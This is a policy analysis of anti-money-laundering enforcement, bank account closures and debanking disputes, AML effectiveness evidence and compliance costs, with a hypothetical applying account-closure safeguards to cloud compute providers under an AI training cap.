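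The United States can punish a foreign bank more harshly by barring it from correspondent accounts at American banks. Without those accounts, the bank can hardly serve customers who trade in dollars. In February 2018 FinCEN proposed to cut off ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, which it accused of institutionalized money laundering. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks, while the measure was still only a proposal, the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail. The threat was credible because closing ABLV would do the United States almost no harm.

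American authorities have been more careful with larger banks. BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 to violating US sanctions and paid almost $9 billion. But New York's regulator suspended its dollar clearing for only one year and only in some business lines, and gave the bank six months to prepare.

### Holding individuals liable

Regulators can personally penalize the manager who decided to save money on compliance. The best-known American case concerns Thomas Haider, chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram until 2008. Swindlers were persuading people to send them money through MoneyGram outlets, and some outlet operators were accomplices. FinCEN alleged that Haider had information from thousands of complaints and the authority to drop suspicious outlets, but failed to act. It also said that the analysts who filed suspicious-activity reports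 did not receive the complaint data.

FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider in 2014 and sued to collect it. He argued that the law allowed such penalties only against companies, but a federal judge rejected that argument in 2016. In 2017 he settled, agreeing to pay $250,000 and accept a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters.

Since 2016, Britain's senior managers regime has required banks to set out each top manager's responsibilities in advance in a written statement, and to make one of them responsible for preventing money laundering. When a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager if it can show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The regime's best-known fines did not involve laundering. Regulators fined the head of Barclays for trying to unmask a whistleblower, and the technology chief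 of TSB over a failed computer migration.

Compliance officers object that they are often blamed for failures when they don't control the budget. At TD, the US compliance officer had no direct authority over the head of the monitoring technology and needed a superior's approval for the budget and hiring. A capable person might refuse such a job if it risked personal ruin. Anyone who accepted it would have a strong reason to report every doubtful customer, since an employee usually can't absorb a large fine the way a bank can. In Takáts's model, this has the same effect as raising the fine until the bank reports everything.

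The British test of reasonable steps answers much of this objection. An officer who asks for more staff in writing and tells the board about the gaps has a defense, and the executive who refuses the request becomes the more natural target. TD's compliance officer would have had a weaker defense, because FinCEN found that the officer gave the board overly optimistic forecasts and did not ask for enough resources. Regulators can also limit over-reporting by penalizing concealment and underfunding of compliance rather than individual missed reports. But the objection is right if regulators usually pursue the compliance officer because that case is easier to prove than one against the chief executive.

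### Whether penalties change how banks behave

The cases above suggest that a penalty often fails to reform the firm that pays it. TD paid $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report a Ponzi scheme in time, a year after HSBC's much larger penalty, yet it let its monitoring stagnate for most of the next decade. UBS broke the promise it made in 2018. MoneyGram signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2012, and in 2018 it agreed to pay another $125 million after prosecutors said it had breached the agreement. But these cases are a biased sample, because repeat offenders get more publicity than firms that reform after their first fine.

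Broader evidence is limited. Köster and Pelster (2017), in *Financial penalties and bank performance*, studied 671 penalties of many kinds on 68 listed banks from 2007 to 2014. Penalties were associated with lower profits before tax but not after tax, which they attributed to banks deducting some of the payments from their taxable income. In the UBS case, FinCEN required the firm to agree not to deduct the penalty. Banks with larger penalties also had higher stock returns, which may mean that investors were relieved to see the cases closed or thought the misconduct had earned more than it cost. The study measured profits and share prices, so it can't show whether the banks' checks improved.

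The Italian study by Gara and colleagues found that banks reported more suspicious transactions after an inspection. TD nearly doubled its anti-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, while it was under investigation and before it had paid anything. Both findings suggest that banks respond to close attention from the authorities. Executives can expect to face that attention while still in the job, whereas a fine may come only after they have left.

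## Account closures, due process and the debanking dispute

Suppose Calder Pumps, the invented Houston exporter, gets a letter from its bank saying that its account will be closed in 30 days. The letter gives no reason. Without an account, Calder can't pay wages or collect money from its buyers in Jordan and Iraq, and the next bank it approaches will wonder why it needs a new one. If the old bank has filed a suspicious-activity report, it isn't allowed to say so. Even if it hasn't filed one, it may think it safer not to explain.

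The bank, a private firm, is closing an account that Calder needs, partly because the government has made it risky to keep such customers. Nobody has heard Calder's side, and the law may forbid the bank to explain its decision fully. People call such closures, and refusals to open an account, debanking, most often when they suspect a political motive.

### Four reasons for the same letter

The bank may suspect a crime because Calder's invoice listed more pumps than its workshop could recondition. In that case, Calder might clear itself by showing that it had bought some pumps ready for sale, but only if someone asked it about the invoice.

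The bank may instead be dropping every exporter paid from Iraq, a practice called de-risking. In that case, better invoices won't help Calder, because the bank never assessed Calder individually.

Or the bank may worry about reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will drive away customers or investors. Suppose a newspaper reports that Calder's owner in Amman finances an unpopular political party. He has broken no law and the bank does not suspect him of money laundering, but it does not want the press to link it to him.

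Finally, a bank may close an account because the account loses money. This commercial choice is hard to distinguish from de-risking, since the cost of enhanced checks is often what makes a small exporter unprofitable.

Public debate often fails to separate these reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. A ban on political discrimination would stop the bank from dropping the owner in Amman over the newspaper story, but the bank could still drop everyone who sells pumps to Iraq.

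### Who loses accounts

British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator. Many of those accounts surely belonged to fraudsters, so we can't infer from the increase how many innocent customers lost theirs.

Charities that work abroad face delays more often than account closures. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, a group that represents them, two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banks. Slow transfers were the most common complaint, and only about 6% had lost an account. Around four in ten had resorted to carrying cash, which is harder to trace than a bank transfer.

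Remittance firms, which migrants use to send money home, have lost accounts in bulk. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer businesses in Britain that it would stop serving them. One was Dahabshiil, the largest such firm serving Somalia, a country with hardly any working banks. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction by arguing that Barclays was dominant, because other banks had already left the market, and was abusing that position. A 2014 settlement gave Dahabshiil a few more months to find alternatives.

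Migrants also have trouble with their own accounts, often because they lack the usual documents. Sometimes the state itself requires an account to be closed, as British law does for some people who are in the country unlawfully. The US government's auditor estimated that 80% of banks near the country's southwest border closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk.

Whole countries can lose access too. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the number of active correspondent banks, which make payments for banks abroad, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of the payments rose. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2016 that only two of nine banks in Belize had kept full correspondent services. Low profits and mergers explain part of the decline, but banks withdrew more from countries with weak controls on dirty money,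 which suggests that compliance risk also mattered.

### Why a bank owes its customer no hearing

The US Constitution requires due process, roughly notice and a fair chance to respond, before the government takes away a person's liberty or property. This requirement seldom applies to private companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a woman in Pennsylvania complained that a private power company had cut off her electricity without notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional claim, even though the state licensed and heavily regulated the company. Four years later, the Court ruled that a city-owned utility in Memphis had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before cutting them off.

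Calder's bank is in the same position as the Pennsylvania company. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the government is responsible for a private firm's decision only if it coerced the firm or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's. Calder could argue that the bank acted only because of federal law, but FinCEN requires the bank to report suspicions and mostly leaves closures to the bank. The discretion that the risk-based approach gives banks therefore also helps shield the government from responsibility for how they use it.

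A customer may have stronger rights when the government freezes its assets over suspected terrorism than when a bank closes its account over vague concerns. In 2011, a US appeals court held that the Treasury had violated due process by freezing the assets of an Oregon charity that it linked to terrorism without properly telling the charity why.

### When official pressure becomes unlawful

Officials who want a business closed can pressure its bank. The best-known American example is Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department began in 2013. The department reasoned that fraudulent merchants need a bank to take money from victims' accounts, so pressuring banks would stop the fraud. It sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud by merchants using its payment system.

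That part was ordinary enforcement. But in 2011 the FDIC, a bank regulator, had published a list of merchant types associated with high-risk activity. The list included lawful payday lenders and ammunition sellers alongside Ponzi schemes, so bankers could read it as advice to stop serving everyone listed. The FDIC withdrew it in 2014.

People still disagree about what happened in Operation Choke Point. President Trump's *Executive Order 14331* (2025), on debanking, describes it as a "well-documented and systemic" effort to push banks away from disfavored industries. The FDIC's inspector general concluded in 2015 that the FDIC had played an inconsequential part and had not used the list to target banks, though some bankers had felt discouraged. But when the FDIC settled a suit by payday lenders in 2019, it acknowledged that some of its employees had acted against its policies. The evidence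 better supports the charge that some officials applied improper pressure than the charge that there was a single coordinated plan.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) sets the clearest legal limit on such pressure. Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator, which was investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, endorsed for its members. The NRA alleged that, after a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she told an insurer it could avoid liability for unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputation risk of dealing with the NRA, and several companies cut ties with it.

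The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), an official may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it in order to punish someone's speech. Courts look at the official's wording and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. Vullo's power to investigate and fine insurers weighed heavily against her. The Court also worried that officials could use intermediaries to suppress groups they had no authority over.

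The NRA's victory did not bring it damages from Vullo. In July 2025 an appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The court reasoned that the link between enforcing the law against an insurer and infringing the NRA's speech was "markedly attenuated", as Mealey's reported in *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. An official who did the same now would find it harder to argue that the law was unclear.

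Even so, *Vullo* wouldn't help Calder much. The case concerns pressure meant to punish speech, and an examiner who discourages banks from serving pump exporters isn't doing that. Calder would also need evidence of the pressure, but US law keeps most of what examiners tell banks confidential, so Calder may never learn that an official was involved.

### Farage, Coutts and the British notice rules

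In June 2023 Nigel Farage, a British politician who had led the Brexit Party, announced that his bank, Coutts, was closing his accounts. Coutts serves wealthy customers and belongs to NatWest, which the British state then partly owned. The BBC reported that Farage no longer had enough money to qualify for an account. He then used data protection law to get the bank's internal papers, in which a committee had discussed his political views and judged them at odds with the bank's values. NatWest's chief executive resigned after admitting that she had discussed his account with a BBC journalist.

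Lawyers hired by NatWest later concluded that Coutts had closed the account lawfully, mainly because it was losing money on Farage, with reputation as a supporting reason. The case was unusual mainly because Farage could see his file. He could not have used data protection law to obtain a suspicious-activity report.

The Farage case is also weak evidence of a wider practice. The FCA said that September that the firms it surveyed had reported no accounts closed mainly for political views. But the FCA relied on what the firms told it, and Farage's bank had needed outside lawyers to establish why it had closed his account.

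The government announced new rules in July 2023, published near-final legislation in March 2024 and confirmed it in 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Presenting the rules to the House of Lords, a minister said that closures were "generally commercial decisions" but that customers must be treated fairly (Hansard's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*).

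Since April 28, 2026, under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a bank that closes an account must normally

- give 90 days' notice, where the old rule required two months,
- explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them,
- tell the customer how to complain to the bank and of any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

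The rules cover only contracts made on or after that date. Someone with an older account, like Farage in 2023, still gets two months' notice and has no general right to reasons. A bank and a larger business may also agree that the rules won't apply between them. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) puts the cost to banks and other payment firms at £76.1 million over ten years and gives no money value for the benefits to customers.

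The exceptions matter most for innocent people under suspicion. A bank owes no notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a customer has used the account for a serious crime. An earlier draft required reasonable belief, but financial firms objected that this standard was too hard to meet when other laws require them to act on suspicion. A bank also owes no notice if it can't complete customer due diligence or if immigration law requires the closure.

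Such exceptions make a bank's failure to give reasons a stronger sign that it suspects the customer. Suppose a bank closes 1,000 accounts a year, 100 of them on suspicion of crime. If nobody gets reasons, a customer whose account is closed has a 10% chance of being a suspect. If the new rules require reasons for everyone except those 100 suspects and 100 people who fall under other exceptions, a customer who gets no reasons has a 50% chance of being a suspect. A launderer can work this out as easily as an honest customer can. Britain seems to have accepted that the rules will unintentionally warn some suspects, in return for fairer treatment of everyone else.

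### The American campaign against debanking

Trump's executive order of August 7, 2025, defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the bank disfavors for political reasons. It gave regulators 180 days to remove reputation risk from their guidance and examination manuals, and 120 days to look for banks with policies that encouraged debanking. The order creates no right that a customer can enforce in court.

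The OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) announced in April that the OCC and the FDIC would no longer criticize banks over reputation risk. The rule also bars them from encouraging banks to close accounts because of customers' views, or solely because of lawful but politically disfavored business. The credit union regulator adopted a similar rule in June. These rules address the kind of pressure that critics saw in Choke Point, but they bind only regulators, so a bank can still close an account on its own initiative.

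The OCC's review of the banks themselves produced preliminary findings in December 2025 and a full report on October 14, 2026. The nine largest national banks it supervises all had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to deny or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The policies restricted sectors including coal, oil exploration, firearms, tobacco, detention facilities and digital assets. The OCC looked at nearly 100,000 complaints and received about 420,000 pages of documents.

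Some of the individual cases are damning, and the rejected customers were not all on one political side. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that PNC declined a credit line to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly turned down a conservative retailer, and employees later altered internal records to remove references to the retailer's politics. Capital One declined abortion-rights groups as well as a gun-rights organization.

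Other cases are weaker. TD raised concerns about the views of an anti-immigration nonprofit that had asked for a pandemic relief loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify. The OCC could not determine how common political refusals were or how much they harmed customers. Its chief, Jonathan Gould, called the report "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. That description is fair for a few customers, but a policy against financing new coal mines is a judgment about an industry. Calling it discrimination assumes that a bank may consider only financial risk.

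Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) reported banking experts' view that the OCC had political motives and that reputation risk is real. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had used a similar argument to oppose the earlier plan to stop regulators from considering such risk. It argued that Signature Bank failed in 2023 partly because of bad publicity from cryptocurrency clients such as the bankrupt exchange FTX. Damage to a bank's reputation can cause it to fail if frightened depositors withdraw their money. But depositors seem unlikely to leave PNC over one loan to a media company, and the OCC found that the banks mostly had no clear standard for telling serious risks from trivial ones.

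One episode suggests how political banks' own judgment could be. According to Brown, Bank of America tried to revive its relationship with a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although the underlying reputational risks had changed little. Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation* says that regulators may later punish banks for following today's requirements. Anti-laundering law still requires banks to refuse some customers. The OCC accepts this but warns that a bank could use compliance as a "pretext". Because suspicion reports are secret, customers can seldom tell whether a bank's suspicion is real or a pretext.

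The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another US regulator, has also promised to act against debanking, though Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* raises doubts about how far the bureau's legal authority extends.

None of these measures gives Calder the reason for its letter. The joint statement on report secrecy comes closest. FinCEN and the other agencies issued it on September 2, 2026, after respondents to a consultation on payment fraud asked how openly banks could talk to customers. Under the statement, the bank may tell Calder that suspicion led to the closure and suggest steps that might resolve the bank's concerns. Morrison Foerster reads the statement as a sign that regulators want banks to be more forthcoming. But the agencies changed no legal requirement, so a cautious bank can still say nothing.

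### When a cloud company cuts off a laboratory

Cloud companies already cut off customers. In January 2021 Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, because it thought Parler was failing to remove violent posts. Amazon gave about a day's warning. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about a month. In July 2025, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended services to the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

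Suppose that an international agreement caps training runs, and that a university laboratory in Nairobi rents 500 chips to train a model of proteins. Two of its researchers log in while visiting Singapore. The cloud company notices the foreign logins and suspects that an outside firm is using the account for part of a forbidden run. The company suspends the account, and the training stops halfway.

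A bank that closes an account normally returns the balance, but a laboratory that loses its cloud account may have its data and half-trained model stuck on the company's machines. Its grant may run out before it can start again elsewhere. Cloud companies could also close accounts for the other reasons banks do. A company might drop all universities in a country under special scrutiny, or a laboratory whose research is unpopular. It might also want the chips for its own models and use the agreement as an excuse, a motive banks rarely have.

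The safeguards should therefore depend on the reason for the cut-off.

| Safeguard | The cloud company suspects no breach | The cloud company suspects a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 days, as in Britain | None, but the laboratory can retrieve its ordinary data |
| Reasons | A full explanation | The facts about the account, without the report or the detection method |
| Deadline | A fixed time to answer a complaint | A fixed time for the national AI unit to confirm or lift the suspension |
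| Independent appeal | An ombudsman | A reviewer who may read the secret report |
| Duty to serve | No refusal of whole classes of customers | Continued access for small jobs far below the cap |

Advance notice and full reasons are the two safeguards that could seriously help a violator. A developer with 90 days' notice could finish a large run or move it to another country. If the cloud company explained that it had linked several accounts through one payment card, the next offender would use several cards. The company could safely tell a developer that it had seen logins from Singapore, which the developer could quickly explain. Handling a half-trained model is harder, because a violator could take it and continue the run elsewhere. The company should store a copy and release it only once the suspicion has cleared.

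A suspension alerts the customer anyway, so a deadline and an appeal afterwards reveal little more. Britain has a precedent for the deadline. A bank that suspects money laundering can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed with a payment, and may go ahead if the agency does not refuse within seven working days. If the agency refuses, it has another 31 days to act, which a court can extend. An AI unit with a similar deadline could not leave the laboratory suspended just by failing to review the case.

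There is an international precedent for the appeal. In 2009 the UN Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests from people to be removed from its Al-Qaida sanctions list, after Europe's top court ruled that such people needed a real way to contest their listing. The ombudsperson gathers information from governments and hears the person concerned. A reviewer for compute would also need technical staff and would have to decide within days, because a laboratory that wins after a year may already have lost its grant and its researchers.

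A duty to serve will probably be the hardest banking safeguard to copy. The EU gives legal residents a right to a basic bank account, and each extra account costs a bank little. Advanced chips are scarce, so a cloud company that had to serve everyone would have to make other customers wait. Banning cloud companies from refusing whole classes of customers, and giving suspended customers a small allowance of computing time, would tie up fewer chips and still protect most ordinary research.

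Governments would also have to decide who is responsible for mistaken cut-offs. If an agreement left cut-offs to companies' judgment, American customers would face the same obstacle as Calder, because a private company would have made the decision. A laboratory would have a much stronger case that the government had to give it a hearing if national law ordered the company to suspend it. Governments may prefer to leave the decision to companies for that reason, so the agreement itself should set out customers' rights.

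All this matters more for compute because so few companies can supply it on a large scale. The United States alone has more than 4,000 banks, so Calder can try another. Suppose the laboratory has three possible suppliers, each with a 5% chance of wrongly refusing it. If they judge independently, all three will refuse it once in 8,000 times. If they share warnings and trust them, all three could refuse it as often as once in 20 times. Shared warnings should therefore expire unless the AI unit confirms them, and each company should have to check the facts for itself before refusing the laboratory. Competition law might also help, as it helped Dahabshiil when Barclays was one of the last banks left in its market.

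## What the evidence says about results and costs

The fines, unread reports and closed accounts would be easier to defend if they reduced crime. But people who say that anti-laundering rules "work" can mean that governments pass the laws, that banks and other firms carry out the checks, that laundering becomes harder and more expensive and the authorities recover some of the money, or that fewer people sell drugs or defraud pensioners because crime pays less. Each of these steps is meant to lead to the next.

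There is far more evidence about money-laundering laws than about the crime they are meant to reduce. Researchers can read the laws and test firms by posing as customers, but launderers don't publish their prices, and nobody can observe how much crime there would be without the rules.

### Laws and effectiveness ratings

By the end of 2021, FATF and its regional bodies had published evaluations of 120 countries in the round that began in 2013. FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012, and that 21% were satisfactory on effectiveness.

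| | Satisfactory laws and rules | High or substantial effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Other countries | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

The work of private firms was among the weakest areas. 97% of countries had low or moderate effectiveness at preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector. Only 10% supervised firms effectively. About half had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9% got good results from them.

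Part of the gap between 76% and 21% comes from timing. FATF updated a country's legal ratings when it passed new laws after its evaluation, but kept the original effectiveness scores. A country that reformed in 2020 could therefore get a better legal rating while its effectiveness score stayed the same, whatever the new law achieved. Timing probably doesn't explain most of the gap, since FATF itself complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

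More recent figures on particular topics look similar. The Travel Rule requires a firm that transfers cryptocurrency to pass on the names of the sender and recipient. By July 2026, 83% of surveyed jurisdictions had passed laws to apply it, up from 73% a year earlier, but FATF (2026) found that many were still working to put the rules into practice. A 2025 FATF report, covered in Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*, found that nearly 70% of assessed jurisdictions were weak at prosecuting terrorist financing.

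Even a good effectiveness rating doesn't show that a country has less money laundering. Assessors look at cases, statistics and interviews, but they have no reliable measure of laundering before and after a reform. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) cites an objection by the social scientists Levi, Reuter and Halliday that FATF's evaluations bear little resemblance to evaluation in social science, which examines how well a policy achieves its goals.

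Country rankings have the same problem. *Basel AML Index 2025* (Boguslavska, 2025) scored 177 jurisdictions on their risk of money laundering and found that the average had barely moved, from 5.30 to 5.28 on a scale where 10 is the worst. FATF's ratings make up 35% of each score, and the index isn't designed to measure how much laundering takes place. A government can therefore improve its country's score by satisfying FATF's assessors, even if the amount of laundering stays the same.

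### Whether firms do the checks

Launderers like shell companies, which have no real business, because their owners can be very hard to identify. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily a stranger could get a shell company. They observe at the start of their book, *Global Shell Games*, that states had quickly passed the required laws, but they argue that compliance depends on the firms that set companies up.

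EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* describes an experiment in which researchers posed as 21 fictitious customers and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms that set up companies for customers, in 180 countries. Every email asked for an anonymous company. The researchers varied the rest at random, so that some customers looked harmless while others looked like corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. Because they randomly assigned the emails to firms, they could attribute consistent differences in the replies to the wording.

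Under FATF's standards, the firms should have asked for proof of identity. In 48% of the replies they did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens complied much better than firms in rich countries. It was more than three times as hard to get an untraceable company in a haven such as the Cayman Islands as in the average developed country, and the United States ranked near the bottom. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), which used data on 1,639 firms in 176 countries, also found lower compliance in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

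The law explains some of this. American law did not require firms that form companies to identify their clients. Tax havens had been under threat of blacklisting since 2000, and many had made such firms obtain licenses and submit to inspection.

Firms were on average more likely to bend the rules when a customer's email hinted at corruption or a bribe. BYU News reported that only a mention of the IRS or a customer who looked like a front for terrorism seemed to deter them. Reminding firms of international standards had little effect, seemingly because they cared about an agency that could punish somebody, and FATF can't punish a firm.

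The experiment went no further than emails, so some firms that seemed willing might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. Banks may also behave differently, because governments inspect them much more closely. US regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations of anti-laundering law each year from 2015 to 2018, according to GAO. A violation can be as small as a late form, so that figure doesn't measure how many of those banks would have accepted a launderer.

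### What grey-listing does to a country's money

Because FATF announces its lists on known dates, economists can compare a country's finances before and after it is listed. But countries get listed when something is already wrong with them, and investors may leave for that reason instead. Banks may also pull back months before the listing, when they hear that an evaluation has gone badly.

In an IMF paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used lasso, a statistical method, to select which of many other influences, such as interest rates and growth, to control for. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the grey list.

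*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, that is $130 million to $260 million, compared with $760 million under Kida and Paetzold's estimate. The newer paper isolates the effect of the listing and excludes money that had already left during the evaluation, which may explain some of the difference. After a country came off the list, inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss.

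Earlier studies disagreed even more. A study of 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 found that listing had little systematic effect, while a 2019 study by Morse found that it reduced growth in foreign banks' lending and deposits by about 15%.

Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, measured payments directly, using monthly counts for 2004 to mid-2014 from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment messages. Listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change consistently. If that still holds, Iraqi buyers should have little more trouble paying Calder Pumps, the invented Houston exporter, than they did before Iraq's listing in June 2026. An Iraqi exporter might have more trouble getting paid from Houston.

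They found that the decline was more likely in payments from countries whose own money-laundering controls were weak. This fits poorly with the idea that strict regulators in rich countries make banks enforce the list.

Together, the newer studies give governments good reason to fear the list, though the size of the damage is uncertain. They don't show that the lost payments were illicit. A migrant's $200 and a launderer's $200,000 each count as one payment in the SWIFT data, and Lagarda and Verastegui say their results are not evidence about laundering or other crime.

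### Drug money in Colombian banks

Better evidence that bank checks can keep dirty money out comes from Colombia, where the government required banks in 2008 to set up systems to manage the risk of laundering. *Drug money and bank lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2026) compares how deposits changed in municipalities with more and less drug trafficking. Drug sales aren't reported, so the paper uses the amount of cocaine that the authorities confiscated in each municipality before the rule to estimate trafficking.

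Deposits in the trafficking areas fell relative to those in other areas. In the working-paper version, Slutzky and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in trafficking, roughly the typical distance from the average, cut deposit growth by 12.4% relative to its earlier level. The decline became noticeable only after 18 months, when prosecutors began to receive many more laundering cases. Traffickers seem to have reacted more to enforcement than to the rule's publication.

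The policy also hurt people who had nothing to do with drugs. Banks that had relied on deposits from trafficking areas had less to lend and cut lending in places with little or no trafficking. The economists matched more than 20,000 firms to their lenders and found that, among small firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the affected banks went with a 9.3% larger fall in sales and a 2.5% larger fall in profits. Satellite images of lights at night, a rough measure of economic activity that includes unregistered businesses, suggested that the activity had disappeared rather than moved to other firms.

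The study is strong evidence that checks can push drug money out of banks, but it did not test whether traffickers earned less. Colombia's capacity to produce cocaine was 31% higher in 2017 than in 2016. That doesn't prove the bank rule failed, because the government had stopped spraying coca fields from the air in 2015, which could also explain the increase.

Some of the money that leaves banks goes into other businesses. *Hiding Filthy Lucre in Plain Sight*, a working paper, links tighter rules in Caribbean financial centers to more business activity in exposed US counties, which suggests that drug cartels moved money from offshore accounts into American front companies. Cash purchases of real estate also rose in those counties. The evidence is indirect, because business records don't show which firms are fronts.

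The simplest measure of whether laundering has become harder would be the fee launderers charge. American officials say that Chinese networks now launder drug money for as little as 1% or 2%, well below what older networks charged. The Chinese networks can charge so little because they resell the dollars to Chinese citizens who want to evade their government's limits on moving money abroad. A trafficker with the right contacts may therefore pay very little even when banks are strict.

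### How much criminal money governments seize

In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1%. The agencies measured different things, since criminals spend some of their proceeds without laundering them.

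Pol's estimate, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), is lower still. He calculated that authorities intercept about $3 billion, or 0.1%, of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. He concluded that the policy has almost no impact on criminal finances and may be the world's least effective policy experiment.

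He also admitted that the data were "poorly validated" and that his findings could not be definitive. The $3 trillion figure is especially doubtful. Many such estimates trace back to a 1998 speech in which the head of the IMF put laundering at 2% to 5% of the world's output, a range that researchers still quote. Even if criminals made only half of Pol's figure, though, the authorities would be intercepting just 0.2%. His claim that governments recover very little therefore holds, and FATF agrees. The Royal Gazette reported that, according to FATF, more than 80% of jurisdictions have low or moderate effectiveness at recovering assets.

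A low seizure rate does not by itself show that the policy barely affects crime. Pol called the rate an "interim proxy" for effectiveness in an earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths?*. It can understate the policy's effect because it leaves out the criminals whom the checks discourage or help to convict. It can also overstate the effect because it includes money that police would have found through informants or searches without any help from a bank.

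The benefit to weigh against the cost of compliance is the crime prevented, not the money recovered. When a court confiscates $1 million, the money moves from a criminal to the state, and society as a whole is not $1 million richer.

### Whether crime falls

Only a few researchers have tried to measure the effect on crime itself. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) relied on the order of FATF evaluations, which is fixed years ahead and so should be unrelated to how a country's crime rate was about to change. More than 85% of the improvement in countries' ratings came in the three years after an evaluation report, so the economists could compare countries under pressure to reform with countries still waiting to be evaluated.

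Recorded laundering cases rose by 31% in the evaluated countries (37% in another version of the abstract). But the economists found no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the following four years.

They warn against concluding that there was no effect. Crime data are noisy, and four years may be too short for a new law to pass, for banks to apply it and for criminals to change their habits. Stricter policing can also raise recorded crime while actual crime falls, so the two effects may cancel out. Ferwerda (2018) described a similar problem with counts of suspicious-activity reports. More reports could mean more laundering, better detection that drives launderers away, or better detection alone.

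The 31% rise is useful evidence that outside pressure gets governments to enforce their laws. The paper reporting it calls the rise a sign that evaluations make the system more effective, which is fair if effectiveness means catching launderers.

### What compliance costs

Some of the most careful cost figures come from GAO, which examined the accounts of 11 American banks for 2018. The cheapest compliance program cost about $14,000 and the most expensive about $21 million. Compliance costs ranged from 0.4% to 2.4% of a bank's operating expenses, and the share tended to be higher at smaller banks. ABA Banking Journal reported that the share was 0.5% and 0.7% at the two largest banks.

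Checking a new customer cost $15 on average, ranging from $5 to $44 between banks, according to Banking Exchange's *The cost of AML compliance for US banks*. Customer due diligence made up 29% of compliance costs and reporting 28%.

Checks on risky customers cost far more than routine ones. Collin and colleagues noted that one British bank told researchers enhanced checks added £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of a correspondent account, which would normally cost no more than £2,400 to maintain. Such costs help explain de-risking, in which banks drop customers they consider risky.

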